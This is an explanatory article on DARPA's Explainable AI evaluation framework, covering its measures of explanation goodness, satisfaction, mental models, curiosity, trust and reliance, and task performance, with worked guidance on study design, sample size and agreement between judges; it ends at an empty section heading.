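# The DARPA Explainable AI Evaluation Framework: Measuring Explanation Goodness, Satisfaction, Mental Models, Trust, Reliance and Performance

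## What the DARPA framework measures and where it came from

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to AI systems, or tools added to them, that give users reasons for outputs or explain how the system works. From 2017 to 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, paid for a program to build such systems and for a way to test whether their explanations help users. The resulting evaluation framework measures how good independent judges find an explanation, how satisfied users are with it, how well they understand the system, whether they trust and rely on the system when they should, and how well the task gets done.

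### Why explanations need testing on people

An image classifier can highlight the patch of a photograph that weighed most in its decision. Even if the highlighting is accurate, the person looking at it may still have no idea when the classifier will be wrong. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 overview, David Gunning and David Aha grant that an automatic score for explainability would be convenient, but they hold that only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps. Gunning managed the program at DARPA, and Aha worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated it, so people on both the funding and evaluation sides shared this view.

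Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, who wrote the measures, argue in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) that explanation is an interaction rather than a property of statements, and that what counts as an explanation depends on what the user needs, already knows and is trying to do. They list ten questions that lead people to seek an explanation, including "How do I use it?", "What did it just do?" and "What do I do if it gets it wrong?" A text that explains how the system works in general may not explain a single odd decision.

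If that is right, nobody can settle how good an explanation is just by reading it. This is slightly at odds with the framework's explanation goodness category, in which judges rate explanations by reading them. Hoffman and colleagues answer that scholars broadly agree on some general virtues, such as clarity and precision, so it is worth having judges assess an explanation before people use it. They add that an explanation can pass this assessment and still fail the people who have to use it.

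### The program

According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), DARPA formulated the program in 2015. It published its call for proposals on 10 August 2016. DARPA started the program because AI had become less intelligible as it became more effective, as the agency explained in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). Early systems reasoned over readable symbols and could print a trace of their steps, whereas deep neural networks and other machine-learning methods build internal representations that provide no such trace. DARPA had two kinds of user in mind: an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue, and an operator deciding how to use an autonomous vehicle on future missions.

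The call also described measuring explanation effectiveness as "a research challenge in its own right". DARPA asked developers to bring their own measurement schemes for the first phase, while a government evaluator would set common test problems and metrics for the second. The agency envisioned three levels of testing: fully automated checks that developers could run constantly, crowdsourced human ratings perhaps once a month, and intensive yearly studies with people doing more complex tasks.

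Work began in May 2017 with eleven developer teams, based at universities and companies such as the University of California, Berkeley, and Raytheon BBN. The Naval Research Laboratory served as evaluator and produced the Explanation Scoring System, a tool for rating the design of user studies. A twelfth team, from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida with partners at Michigan Technological University and the firm MacroCognition, studied the psychology of explanation and wrote the measures. The first formal evaluations, in which users worked with and without explanations, took place in the fall of 2018. Hoffman and colleagues published their full account of the measures that December, so researchers were evidently still working them out while the developer teams were running studies.

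The studies had drawn 12,700 participants by July 2021, according to a slide deck on the program by Matt Turek of DARPA (Turek, in *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*). About 10,800 of them took part alone, for example on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and a researcher guided the other 1,900. That split probably helped make short questionnaires attractive, since researchers can't conduct a probing interview with someone taking part alone online.

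### How the list of classes changed

People who cite "the DARPA framework" may mean any of several lists. The earliest is on a slide from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), which Gunning presented to prospective bidders the day after the call came out. It includes user satisfaction, mental model, task performance, trust assessment and, as extra credit, correctability, meaning the user's ability to find and correct the system's errors. DARPA described the list as running roughly from easy to hard, and thought most machine-learning techniques of the time could not support correction. More than a year later, a program update also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) still used the same list, next to an early diagram from the IHMC team.

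Hoffman and colleagues' 2018 report gives the fullest version of the framework, and Gunning and Aha's overview gives the most compact. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) is the IHMC team's revised journal version of the 2018 report.

| Class | Gunning, 2016 | Hoffman and colleagues, 2018 | Gunning and Aha, 2019 | *Measures for explainable AI*, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | absent | seven-question checklist | included | same checklist |
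| Explanation satisfaction | clarity and utility ratings | eight-item scale | included | seven-item scale |
| Mental model | included | included | included | included |
| Curiosity | absent | six-box checklist | absent | same checklist |
| Trust and reliance | "trust assessment" | eight-item trust scale | included | same scale |
| Task performance | included | included | included | included |
| Correctability | extra credit | one possible performance measure | extra credit in the reprinted 2016 list, absent from the newer table of measures | one possible performance measure |
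| Accuracy of the AI model | separate from explanation measures | absent | separate from explanation measures | absent |

The IHMC team added explanation goodness, writing that their empirical work led them to separate a judgment researchers make beforehand from one users make afterwards. Only that team's documents include curiosity, and only DARPA's include the accuracy of the AI model. DARPA expected a tension between accuracy and explainability, so it wanted to know whether providing explanations made a system's predictions worse than those of an ordinary system without explanations.

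The 2018 report by Hoffman and colleagues refers to "four major classes of measures" but covers six topics: goodness, satisfaction, mental models, curiosity, trust and reliance, and performance. The four classes most likely come from the team's diagram of the explanation process. In the version printed by Gunning and Aha, four boxes represent assessments (goodness criteria and tests of satisfaction, understanding and performance), while trust appears as a stage in the process with no test attached. Whether a study "covers the framework" therefore depends on which list is used.

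The 2023 changes to the instruments are modest. The team dropped the satisfaction item that overlapped with trust, on whether the explanation lets users judge when to trust the system, and changed "I understand" to "I know" in the opening item.

### What each class means

Suppose a navigation app tells a driver to leave the motorway two exits early and adds a line about a crash ahead.

*Explanation goodness* is how well an explanation meets general criteria, as judged in advance by people who did not build the system. Here, an engineer from another company reads the line about the crash and decides whether it is clear and detailed enough. *Explanation satisfaction* is how well users feel they understand what the system explained to them, after working with it. The driver, after a month with the app, reports whether its reasons made sense. The IHMC team's questions for judges and users are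 nearly the same, so the two measures differ in who answers and when. Because satisfaction is only a feeling, the team notes in the 2023 article, people may call themselves satisfied while their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

A *mental model* is the user's understanding of how the system works, what it will do and where it fails. The driver may have worked out that the app infers traffic from other people's phones, and so may expect it to miss a flooded lane that nobody has tried yet. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish this from a "user model", a computer's representation of the person.

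*Curiosity* here means wanting to know something particular about the system, as when the driver taps the screen to find out why the route changed. The team includes it because it leads people to seek explanations, and because a bad explanation can suppress it. A user who is overwhelmed by detail, or embarrassed by how little they know, may stop asking and keep a mistaken picture of the system.

*Trust* is the user's attitude toward the system, and *reliance* is what the user does with its advice. The driver can express confidence in the app but ignore its advice to leave the motorway, or complain about the app and take the exit anyway. Trust and reliance are *appropriate* when they match the system's actual merits, so that the driver follows the app when it is right and ignores it when it directs them toward a closed bridge. Achieving this is harder than simply increasing trust. Hoffman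 and colleagues stress that mistrust can also be justified, and that a person normally trusts a system for some tasks and mistrusts it for others.

The documents do not clearly separate attitude from behavior. The shortest trust questionnaires that Hoffman and colleagues describe contain two questions, whether you trust the machine's outputs and whether you would follow its advice. They label the second "reliance", although the answer is self-reported, and elsewhere they classify reliance under performance.

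*Task performance* is how well the user, or the user and the AI together, do the job the system supports, for example whether the driver arrives sooner. Hoffman and colleagues call the user, the AI and the task together the *work system*. In evaluating it, they look beyond speed to questions such as how easily the user can correct the AI, or whether an efficient system makes the workplace miserable.

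Researchers can ask users to predict what the AI will do next and count the correct predictions. Gunning and Aha classify this as a measure of mental models, while Hoffman and colleagues list it both as a way to elicit mental models and as a measure of the user's performance. Two studies can therefore both report that explanations improved "performance" when one measured better decisions and the other measured better predictions of the AI. It is clearer to use "task performance" only for how well the job itself is done.

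### The process model, and its standing as a hypothesis

The IHMC team connected the classes in a diagram. In their account, a user first receives some instruction in the system and forms an initial mental model of the task and the AI. The user then starts work, and the system gives recommendations with explanations. A good explanation satisfies the user and improves the mental model, which helps the user do the job better. The user may begin with rather indiscriminate trust or mistrust, but with experience this gives way to appropriate trust and reliance, so that the user relies on the system when that is warranted.

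Hoffman and colleagues introduce this sequence with the words "by hypothesis". Their chapter on performance draws out what ought to follow if it is true:

- Users who receive satisfying explanations should perform better.
- Performance should depend on how correct and complete the user's mental model is.
- Trust may affect performance.
- Reliance should be appropriate once users have had the chance to explore where the system's competence ends.

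Gunning and Aha are more cautious in their summary, where they say that the system's recommendations and the user's mental model may raise or lower task performance.

If satisfaction reliably led to understanding, and understanding to performance, researchers could use a two-minute questionnaire in place of a long and expensive experiment. Hoffman and colleagues caution against one such shortcut, treating a performance score as a measure of the user's mental model. They cite work on a simulated industrial process in which operators could perform well with a limited or even incorrect understanding. They suggest comparing the mental models of the best and worst performers with an expert's.

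They also thought that trust could fall as well as rise. In one trajectory they sketch, a skeptical user hears a good explanation and comes to trust the system with good reason. The system then makes a mistake that no human would make, and the user starts to doubt everything it produces, a swing that the arrows in the diagram don't obviously show. The user reaches appropriate trust only after further explanation and experience.

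By 2023 the team had moved further from the diagram. *Measures for explainable AI* calls it "deficient for a variety of reasons" as a psychological or cognitive model, but keeps it as a map of the points where researchers need to measure something. Several of the reasons come up elsewhere in the article. People seldom make sense of a complex system in one pass through fixed stages. Trust does not settle at a single ideal value. Performance would benefit if the user and the AI could hold a dialogue, which the diagram leaves out. So finding that users are satisfied does not test the rest of the chain.

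### Reliability, validity and the missing thresholds

Four of the six classes lean on checklists or questionnaires, so some vocabulary from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, is unavoidable.

*Reliability* is whether a questionnaire's items give consistent scores. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For a questionnaire of *k* items,

alpha = (*k* / (*k* − 1)) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores).

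When people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the variance of the total scores is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and Cronbach's alpha approaches 1.

*Validity* is whether the items measure what they are meant to measure. An item has face validity if it plainly refers to the thing in question, and a questionnaire has construct validity if it covers the concept as the accepted theory defines it. Reliability does not guarantee either. Five differently worded questions about whether users like the interface would produce a high alpha without measuring whether anyone understood the explanation. Hoffman and colleagues confuse reliability with validity when they report high alphas as the result of validity analyses of older trust scales. They also use "discriminant validity" for whether ratings separate good explanations from bad ones. Psychometricians more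 often use the term for whether a questionnaire measures something distinct from related concepts, which is also worth checking here because satisfaction and trust are so closely related.

*Factor analysis* is a statistical method for estimating how many underlying qualities, or factors, a set of items reflects, based on which items rise and fall together. It can reveal factors that the people who wrote the items didn't expect. Hoffman and colleagues describe a 2011 trust scale, developed with a luggage-screening task, whose author started with belief, confidence and dependability. Factor analysis revealed two more factors, a general propensity to trust and liking.

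These measures don't establish how high a score has to be. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish a *measure*, which is a scale, from a *metric*, which is a threshold on that scale for what is good enough, and they write that "Metrics come from policy." In their example, a surgeon who specializes in carpal tunnel syndrome and succeeds less than 90 percent of the time might well be in trouble, while a spinal surgeon who succeeds 90 percent of the time would look exceptional. Success rate is the measure in both cases, but the thresholds differ because the stakes and the difficulty differ.

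By that definition, *Metrics for Explainable AI* contains no metrics, as its authors acknowledge, and the 2023 version has "Measures" in its title instead. An average satisfaction score of 3.8 out of 5 is therefore neither a pass nor a fail until someone responsible for the application decides what score it needs. In 2023 the team added that a high threshold may not be enough, because a work system that is right 95 percent of the time may make its remaining errors in the rare cases where they do the most damage. Researchers still want agreed standards. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reporting on a 2025 seminar about evaluating XAI, list standardized metrics among its key themes, along with how to build understanding, trust and reliance into evaluations.

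## Planning the user study

The framework provides scales but no passing scores, so researchers have to decide before the study what result would count in an explanation's favor. "Our explanations help users" is too vague to test. "Analysts who see the explanation find more vehicles" is a claim about task performance, which a team can test by counting the vehicles analysts find. "Users can tell when the AI is likely to be wrong" is a claim about mental models and, if users act on what they know, about reliance too. A high satisfaction score would not directly support either claim, because it is only a hypothesis that satisfaction leads to better understanding and performance.

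It makes sense to use the class of measure that matches the claim as the main one, and to add others only where they would help interpret the result. If task performance doesn't improve, for instance, a test of mental models can distinguish users who never understood the explanation from users who understood it but didn't benefit. Hoffman (2022), in a slide deck on assessing AI systems, advises against trying to include every measure. Adding measures also raises the risk of a false positive. If an explanation has no effect and a team tests five independent measures, each with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. A team that picks its main measure after seeing the data can therefore easily mistake a chance result for a real effect.

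Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2022), in *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems*, suggest a "premortem", in which the team spends less than an hour listing reasons the project might not work, including faults in the evaluation. They also want the evaluation team to include expert operators alongside specialists in human-computer interaction and psychological methods. Similarly, Gunning and colleagues report that the DARPA program's most effective teams combined computer science with fields such as experimental psychology.

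### A running example

An invented study will serve as the running example. An AI marks each of 40 aerial photographs as containing a vehicle or not, and it is right on 32 of them. The researchers randomly assign 120 participants to two groups of 60. One group sees only the AI's answer, and the other also sees an explanation, which highlights the part of the photograph that most influenced the answer. Participants first judge each photograph alone, then see the AI's output and may change their answer. Working alone, they get 28 of the 40 right on average.

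The claim is that people who see the explanation end up with more correct answers, so the main measure is the number of correct final answers out of 40.

### The four conditions

Gunning and Aha list four experimental conditions for the program's studies:

- *No explanation*: participants use the explainable system, but see only its answers.
- *Full explanation*: the system explains every recommendation, decision and action.
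- *Partial explanation*: the researchers strip out part of the explanation, to find out what that part contributes.
- *Non-explainable baseline*: participants use a state-of-the-art system that offers no explanations.

Participants see answers without explanations in both the no-explanation and baseline conditions, but a different AI produces the answers in each. Including both conditions is useful because DARPA expected explainable models to lose some accuracy.

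| Comparison | What changes | What a difference reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation and no explanation | the explanation | whether seeing it matters |
| Full and partial explanation | the part removed | what that part adds |
| No explanation and baseline | the AI itself | what users gain or lose from the explainable model before they read any explanation |
| Full explanation and baseline | both | whether to replace the present system |

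Suppose another AI was right on 36 photographs, more than the AI in the photograph study, but gave no explanations. The highlights might help people use the study's AI and still leave them doing worse than people using the more accurate one. The researchers would not find this out if they tested only the no-explanation and full-explanation conditions. Those conditions are enough to test whether highlights help, but not to decide which system to buy.

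All four conditions include an AI. The two-step procedure in the example still shows what participants could do unaided, because they give a first answer before seeing the AI's. But people who have just committed to an answer may be less willing to switch to the AI's than people who see it straight away, so the researchers may underestimate how far people would follow the AI in ordinary use.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations raise user satisfaction whatever their quality or correctness, so outperforming a no-explanation condition is poor evidence that an explanation is good. The partial-explanation condition helps only if the researchers remove something that should matter.

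A more direct remedy is to add a condition with a deliberately bad explanation. When Hoffman and colleagues tested their satisfaction scale, they gave people sparse explanations of things like cruise control, with irrelevant details and some false statements. The equivalent in the photograph study would be to highlight a randomly chosen patch. If people liked random highlights as much as real ones, their satisfaction would have little to do with what the highlights showed. For a study whose main claim concerns satisfaction, this condition is probably more useful than the baseline.

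### Tasks, cases and users

The program's studies came from data analytics and autonomy, the fields of the analysts and operators DARPA had in mind. *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface* (Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues, 2019) presents a data analytics task in which the interface used a causal model to describe a classifier's output on pedestrian detection. The photograph study is similar but simpler.

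Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues say that developers oversimplify evaluations. Developers imagine themselves as users and assume what users need, then test the system on "toy" problems without the context of the real work, so the results may not carry over. The researchers also object to evaluations that use only crowd workers. Novices can show how people first learn a task, but the researchers consider it "absolutely necessary" to include experienced operators.

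By that standard, the photograph study has a weakness if its 120 participants are crowd workers and the tool is for image analysts. An analyst may have other photographs of the same place, or know that the army there parks its trucks under trees. A sensible compromise would be to keep the large online study for its precision and repeat the task with a few analysts, using the kind of material they work with. If the results disagree, the analysts' should count for more, at least as a reason to investigate further.

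The task must also be hard enough for help to improve people's scores. People who get 39 of the 40 photographs right alone can improve by only one, compared with 12 for people who get 28 right. Turek lists sufficient difficulty among the program's lessons, and the same slide notes that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, particularly on edge cases. A study that used only photographs the AI gets right would therefore miss most of an explanation's value.

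The AI in the example makes only eight errors, so one participant's rate of going along with them can only move in steps of 12.5 percentage points. Adding photographs that the AI gets wrong would give a finer measure, but it would also make the AI less accurate in the study than in real use, and participants would be right to trust it less. If the researchers oversample errors, they should not present the resulting trust scores as trust in the real system. Adding more photographs in the same proportions avoids the problem, as long as participants don't get tired.

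### When to give each instrument

Independent judges can rate explanation goodness before researchers recruit any participants, but users can complete the Explanation Satisfaction Scale only after receiving at least one explanation. Its items refer to "this explanation", so a control group that receives no explanations can't answer them. Researchers who want satisfaction scores from both groups have to reword the items, which makes it a slightly different scale.

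Trust takes longer to measure. Hoffman and colleagues write that their trust scale assumes "considerable experience" with the system, though they don't say how much, and that it works better after a period of use than immediately after an explanation. They recommend measuring trust repeatedly, because the older scales they reviewed all treat it as a fixed state, measured once at the end. They suggest using selected items after individual trials, and the full scale partway through and again at the end. Turek also reports that measures can change over time, which a single questionnaire could not reveal.

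Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one task to assess mental models, but they don't require every participant to do them. They consider a representative set of 10 to 12 participants enough, and suggest that if the quality of those people's mental models correlates with their performance, later studies might measure performance alone. Using a subset is practical because interviews and diagrams take hours to analyze. But relying on performance alone in later studies is risky. With 12 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5 percent level, so the evidence for the link could be weak. It also conflicts with the team's own caution about inferring understanding from performance.

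The mental model tasks should come last, because participants can improve their understanding by putting it into words. Those who explained the AI to an interviewer halfway through might do better on the remaining photographs for that reason alone.

| Point in the photograph study | What participants do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Every photograph | judge alone, see the AI's answer, give a final answer | reliance and task performance |
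| After photograph 20 | complete the XAI Trust Scale | trust |
| After photograph 40 | complete the XAI Trust Scale again; the explanation group also completes the Explanation Satisfaction Scale | trust and satisfaction |
| At the very end | 12 participants, six from each group, do an interview and a diagram | mental model |

Twenty photographs may be too few for the first trust rating, but whether participants learn the right answer after each photograph affects the rating more. The researchers in the example don't reveal the answer, since analysts at work would seldom find out so soon. Participants' trust can then change only in response to errors they notice themselves.

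### Trigger questions and the Curiosity Checklist

This timetable has no fixed time for measuring curiosity, because the instrument depends on the user asking for something. It is based on a table in which Hoffman and colleagues pair each of ten questions that trigger a need for explanation with the goal behind it. The third column below adds what might answer each question in the photograph study.

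| Trigger question | User's goal | A possible answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How do I use it? | get the main task done | instructions for reading the AI's marks |
| How does it work? | the satisfaction of understanding the system as a whole | a sketch of what the AI learned from |
| What did it just do? | the satisfaction of understanding one decision | the highlight |
| What does it achieve? | understand its functions and uses | a note that it looks for vehicles only |
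| What will it do next? | trust based on being able to observe and predict it | its answers on similar photographs |
| How much effort will this take? | feel effective and finish the task | the usual time per photograph |
| What do I do if it gets it wrong? | avoid mistakes | how to overrule it |
| How do I avoid the failure modes? | reduce errors | a warning about deep shadow |
| What would it have done if x were different? | settle curiosity about the system | the same photograph without the shadow |
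| Why didn't it do z? | settle curiosity about one decision | its reason for ignoring a trailer |

The table is most useful early on, for checking that the explanation and the test concern the same question. A highlight addresses "What did it just do?" and perhaps hints at "Why didn't it do z?" If the researchers test whether participants know the AI's failure modes, they are testing knowledge that the highlight was unlikely to provide. That may be a fair test if users need the knowledge, but low scores would mean that the tool lacks a kind of explanation, not that highlights are bad.

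The Curiosity Checklist turns some of these questions into boxes that participants tick whenever they ask for an explanation. Five boxes are for wanting to know what the AI just did, whether they understand it correctly, what it will do next, why it didn't make a different decision, and what it would have done if something had been different. The sixth is for surprise at the AI's actions. The IHMC team wrote the checklist because existing curiosity questionnaires measure a personality trait, with items such as "I like to discover new places to go."

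*Measures for explainable AI* gives four uses for the responses. Developers can feed them into the system so that it tailors its explanations to them, and researchers can use them to learn which of the AI's operations need explaining. The responses may also reveal that the way the AI explains itself discourages curiosity. The number of boxes ticked can serve as an independent variable that measures depth of curiosity. This last use needs care because researchers don't assign participants' levels of curiosity. If those who tick more boxes also learn more, the cause could be their motivation or skill.

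The checklist fits poorly with the program's full-explanation condition, in which every answer comes with an explanation and participants don't have to ask for one. To use it in the photograph study, the researchers would have to show the highlight only when participants press a button. They would then be testing the effect of offering an explanation, which some participants would ignore. Filling in the checklist repeatedly might also teach participants to stop asking. The checklist omits practical reasons for asking, such as wanting to know how to avoid failures, so a box marked "other" with room to write would be an easy improvement.

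### How many participants

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers conventionally aim for 80 percent. For the photograph study, we assume that participants' scores have the same standard deviation, σ, in both groups of *n* people.

1. The difference between the two group averages has a standard error of σ × √(2/*n*). With 60 people per group, that is 0.183σ.
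2. To be significant at the 5 percent level in a two-sided test, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 0.36σ.
3. For the observed difference to clear that bar 80 percent of the time, the true difference must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above it, or 0.15σ.

The sum is 0.51σ, so groups of 60 can detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. If final scores have a standard deviation of four photographs, this difference is about two photographs out of 40.

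Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation would take about 250 people per group. Splitting the same 120 people across all four of the program's conditions would leave 30 in each, and the smallest difference the researchers could reliably detect between any two would rise to 0.72 standard deviations. A team with a fixed budget is usually better off with fewer conditions.

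Gunning and colleagues describe three major evaluations in the program. If all eleven developer teams took part in each, the 12,700 participants average roughly 385 per team per evaluation.

The researchers who developed the program's measures came to think that studies like these were often larger and more complex than necessary. *"Minimum Necessary Rigor" in empirically evaluating human–AI work systems* (Klein, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) argues that assessment has to be efficient as well as effective, and that testing a prototype cannot require long series of large, complex experiments. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues had already recommended small studies aimed at particular hypotheses. They write that if ten participants show no clear gain, "something is very wrong with the system design."

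The framework paper cites a 1993 project in which David Klinger and colleagues redesigned a workstation for operators on AWACS, an airborne radar platform. The 18 operators had about five hours with the new interface, compared with hundreds on the old one, but still performed notably better than in archived records of earlier performance. A comparison with old records can't rule out that operators try harder during a study, but a marked gain after so little practice is hard to dismiss.

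Whether ten people per group are enough depends on how large a gain would matter. A study with two groups of ten can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.25 standard deviations or more, which in the example is five photographs out of 40. It would usually miss a gain of two photographs. Ten people per group are a reasonable first screen for a tool that is supposed to transform a job, as the AWACS redesign was, but far too few for comparing two styles of highlight, which is roughly the kind of comparison most XAI research makes.

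The same paper supplies thresholds from prospective users, which the framework lacks. One stakeholder said he would drop any AI system that he couldn't understand within ten trials. Another would welcome a tool only if it enabled success on 85 percent of the key tasks at first use. If participants in the photograph study applied such strict standards, few would get as far as the first trust questionnaire.

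### The Explanation Scoring System

DARPA originally planned to compare the developer teams on common test problems. According to Gunning and colleagues, it soon became clear that exploring varied approaches across many domains would be more valuable. The teams' results were then no longer directly comparable, which is presumably why the evaluators at the Naval Research Laboratory, led by Eric Vorm, turned to rating the studies instead. For the program's final year, they developed the Explanation Scoring System, which numerically rates the technical and methodological soundness of a study's design. It covers the task, domain, explanations, explanation interface, users, hypothesis, data collection and analysis.

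A high rating means the study was fit to answer its question, so even a highly rated study can find that an explanation has no effect. The eight elements can also serve as a checklist before data collection. The photograph study would rate well on its hypothesis, which is single and stated in advance, and on data collection, which records both the first and final answers. It would rate lower on users and domain until some analysts took part.

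Researchers still want common ground. Reusable experiment designs were one of the main aims of the 2025 seminar that Stumpf and colleagues report on. Such designs would let teams share a method even when they can't share a test problem.

Studies in the program also needed ethical approval before they could start. A local Institutional Review Board, which protects people who take part in research, reviewed each protocol, and then a Department of Defense office reviewed both the protocol and the board's findings. Researchers elsewhere may need only a local board's review, but they need to allow time for it, especially if they plan to show some participants deliberately false explanations.

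## Having independent judges rate the explanations

A study can collect evidence of explanation goodness first, because this takes only outside judges and some sample explanations. The judges use the Explanation Goodness Checklist, which Hoffman and colleagues drew from the research literature. For each explanation, a judge marks seven statements yes or no. The last column of the table below shows how a judge in the photograph study might answer for one highlight.

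| Item | What a yes means | A highlight around a truck |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | it helps me understand how the system works | yes, for this one answer |
| Satisfaction | it is satisfying | yes |
| Detail | it is sufficiently detailed | yes |
| Completeness | it is sufficiently complete | no, it gives a place but no reason |
| Actionability | it helps me know how to use the system | no |
| Accuracy | it lets me know how accurate or reliable the system is | no |
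| Trustworthiness | it lets me know how trustworthy the system is | no |

Four of the answers are no, but only the one on completeness is much of a criticism, because the designers never intended the highlight to show how to use the AI or how accurate it is. Hoffman and colleagues give no rule for adding up the answers, and a total of three out of seven would hide which of the no answers matter. Reporting the share of yes answers on each item is more useful. The wording may also need adjusting, because several items concern how the system works in general, while a highlight explains only one of the AI's answers.

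### Who judges, and what they should see

Hoffman and colleagues want the judges to be researchers or domain experts. Developers can use the checklist while designing their explanations, but their own answers are not evidence that the explanations are good. Dodge and Burnett (2020) observe in *Position* that designers nevertheless often judge goodness themselves. For the photograph study, a researcher from another laboratory and an image analyst would make a good pair, since the analyst would know whether a shadow is a sensible cue. They should work separately, and early enough for the developers to fix the explanations. The people running the study could also include some randomly placed highlights, for the same reason as in the user study.

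The judges also need to see more than the developers' best examples. A sample of 20 from the 40 photographs could include all eight that the AI gets wrong. Dodge and Burnett go further, arguing that judges should assess the *template* that generates the explanations. Their example is a system that predicts whether offenders will reoffend and explains each prediction by counting similar people in its training data. One explanation supports the prediction "likely to reoffend" by reporting that 93 of 151 similar people reoffended. Another explanation for the same prediction reports that only two of eight did, which contradicts the prediction. This can happen because the classifier doesn't make its predictions by counting similar people.

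Such cases are rare enough that a user who reads a dozen explanations may never see one. Dodge and Burnett found them by running the template on a whole test set and plotting the percentages. They also imagine a template that mentions only the similar people who did reoffend. It would never contradict itself, but it would hide relevant information. They expect most people to consider this template worse, but they know of no way to measure how much worse. A judge who saw only its output might find it more satisfying.

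### Checking whether the judges agree

XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a page in the toolkit that gathers the DARPA program's products, says that data on the checklist's reliability would be useful. Until such data exist, researchers have to check in each study how well their own judges agree. Suppose two judges answer the item on detail for 20 highlights. Both say yes to 11 and no to four. Only the first says yes to three others, and only the second says yes to the remaining two.

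1. The judges agree on 15 of the 20, so observed agreement is 0.75.
2. The first judge says yes 70 percent of the time and the second 65 percent. If they answered at those rates without looking at the highlights, they would both say yes with probability 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455, and both say no with probability 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.56.
3. *Cohen's kappa* is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible: (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.43.

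A value of 0.43 is moderate by a common rule of thumb, but with 20 highlights the approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.86. Halving the interval's width would take 80 highlights.

With a value this low, the judges should first discuss the five highlights they split on. Perhaps one wanted the patch to trace the vehicle's outline and the other was content with its location. They can then write down a rule and rate a fresh set. The researchers should also report kappa from that set, because the judges will naturally agree on the first 20 after discussing them. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), three experts reached a kappa of 0.71 after an hour discussing the criteria and some sample entries, but the study had no untrained panel for comparison.

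Written descriptions of each score may also help. *KEA Explain* (2025) provides them for scores from 1 to 5. For example, a 3 for detail means the explanation is adequate but could go deeper. Its description of a 2, "Somewhat detailed", still leaves a lot to the judge's interpretation. Listing what the explanation has to contain would leave less.

Averaging over more judges is another remedy. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, asked 167 people recruited online to rate 85 explanations, with about 24 rating each one. Individual raters agreed poorly. Averaging their ratings improved reliability, but only to a modest level.

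Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. If both judges say yes to 18 of 20 highlights, and each says yes alone to one of the other two, they agree 90 percent of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero. Researchers should therefore report raw agreement alongside kappa.

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement between judges. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026), four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists rated explanations of an automatic controller. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.26 for clarity, 0.12 for accuracy and 0.14 for trust. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, like kappa, but also handles several judges and graded scores. It is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha. The experts agreed more about which explanations were better than others, so pairwise comparisons may work where scores fail. The 48 raters in *Can Large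 Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), who did not need expertise in explainability, reached 0.71 on one type of explanation and 0.64 on another. Having only two defined dimensions to score probably helped them agree, though the two studies also used different explanations.

Choosing a more lenient statistic is the wrong way to deal with low agreement. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.01, but claims strong practical consistency because 76 to 78 percent of ratings fell within one point of each other. Two judges picking at random among three neighboring scores would be that close about 78 percent of the time. The paper attributes the low alpha to experts rating more strictly than other people. Researchers can check this explanation by reporting results separately for each level of expertise.

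### What the checklist leaves out

Judges may disagree partly because of the items themselves. "Helps me understand" and "is satisfying" describe a reader's reaction, so two judges can read the same explanation correctly and still answer differently. Liedeker and colleagues asked lay participants about accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the answers. Experts may separate these qualities better, but the seven checklist items may still measure far fewer than seven distinct qualities.

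The checklist also overlaps heavily with the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, the questionnaire for users. Hoffman and colleagues defend the overlap by arguing that different people answer the two at different times. Dodge and Burnett add that satisfaction, unlike goodness, relates to a task.

This defense is convincing for detail and completeness, where an expert may notice a gap that a newcomer would miss. It is much weaker for "is satisfying", because we learn little about the explanation or its eventual users from an expert's satisfaction. Members of the same team later described goodness measures as either objective or possible to examine independently of a user (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021, *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*), and "is satisfying" fits that description badly. A better item might ask the judge to predict whether an intended user would understand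 the explanation, and the user study could then test that prediction.

The more serious omission from the seven items is faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation is true to what the AI computed. The accuracy item concerns whether the explanation reveals how accurate the *system* is. XAITK lists accuracy to the thing being explained among the marks of a good explanation. A slide deck from the following year, Hoffman (2019), puts "Veridicality or Fidelity" at the top of the criteria in the literature. Hoffman and colleagues' own deliberately bad account of cruise control includes the false claim that the device adjusts the car's gears to keep the engine speed constant. A judge who knew nothing about cars could still rate that account clear, detailed and complete.

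### Soundness, completeness and a computed test

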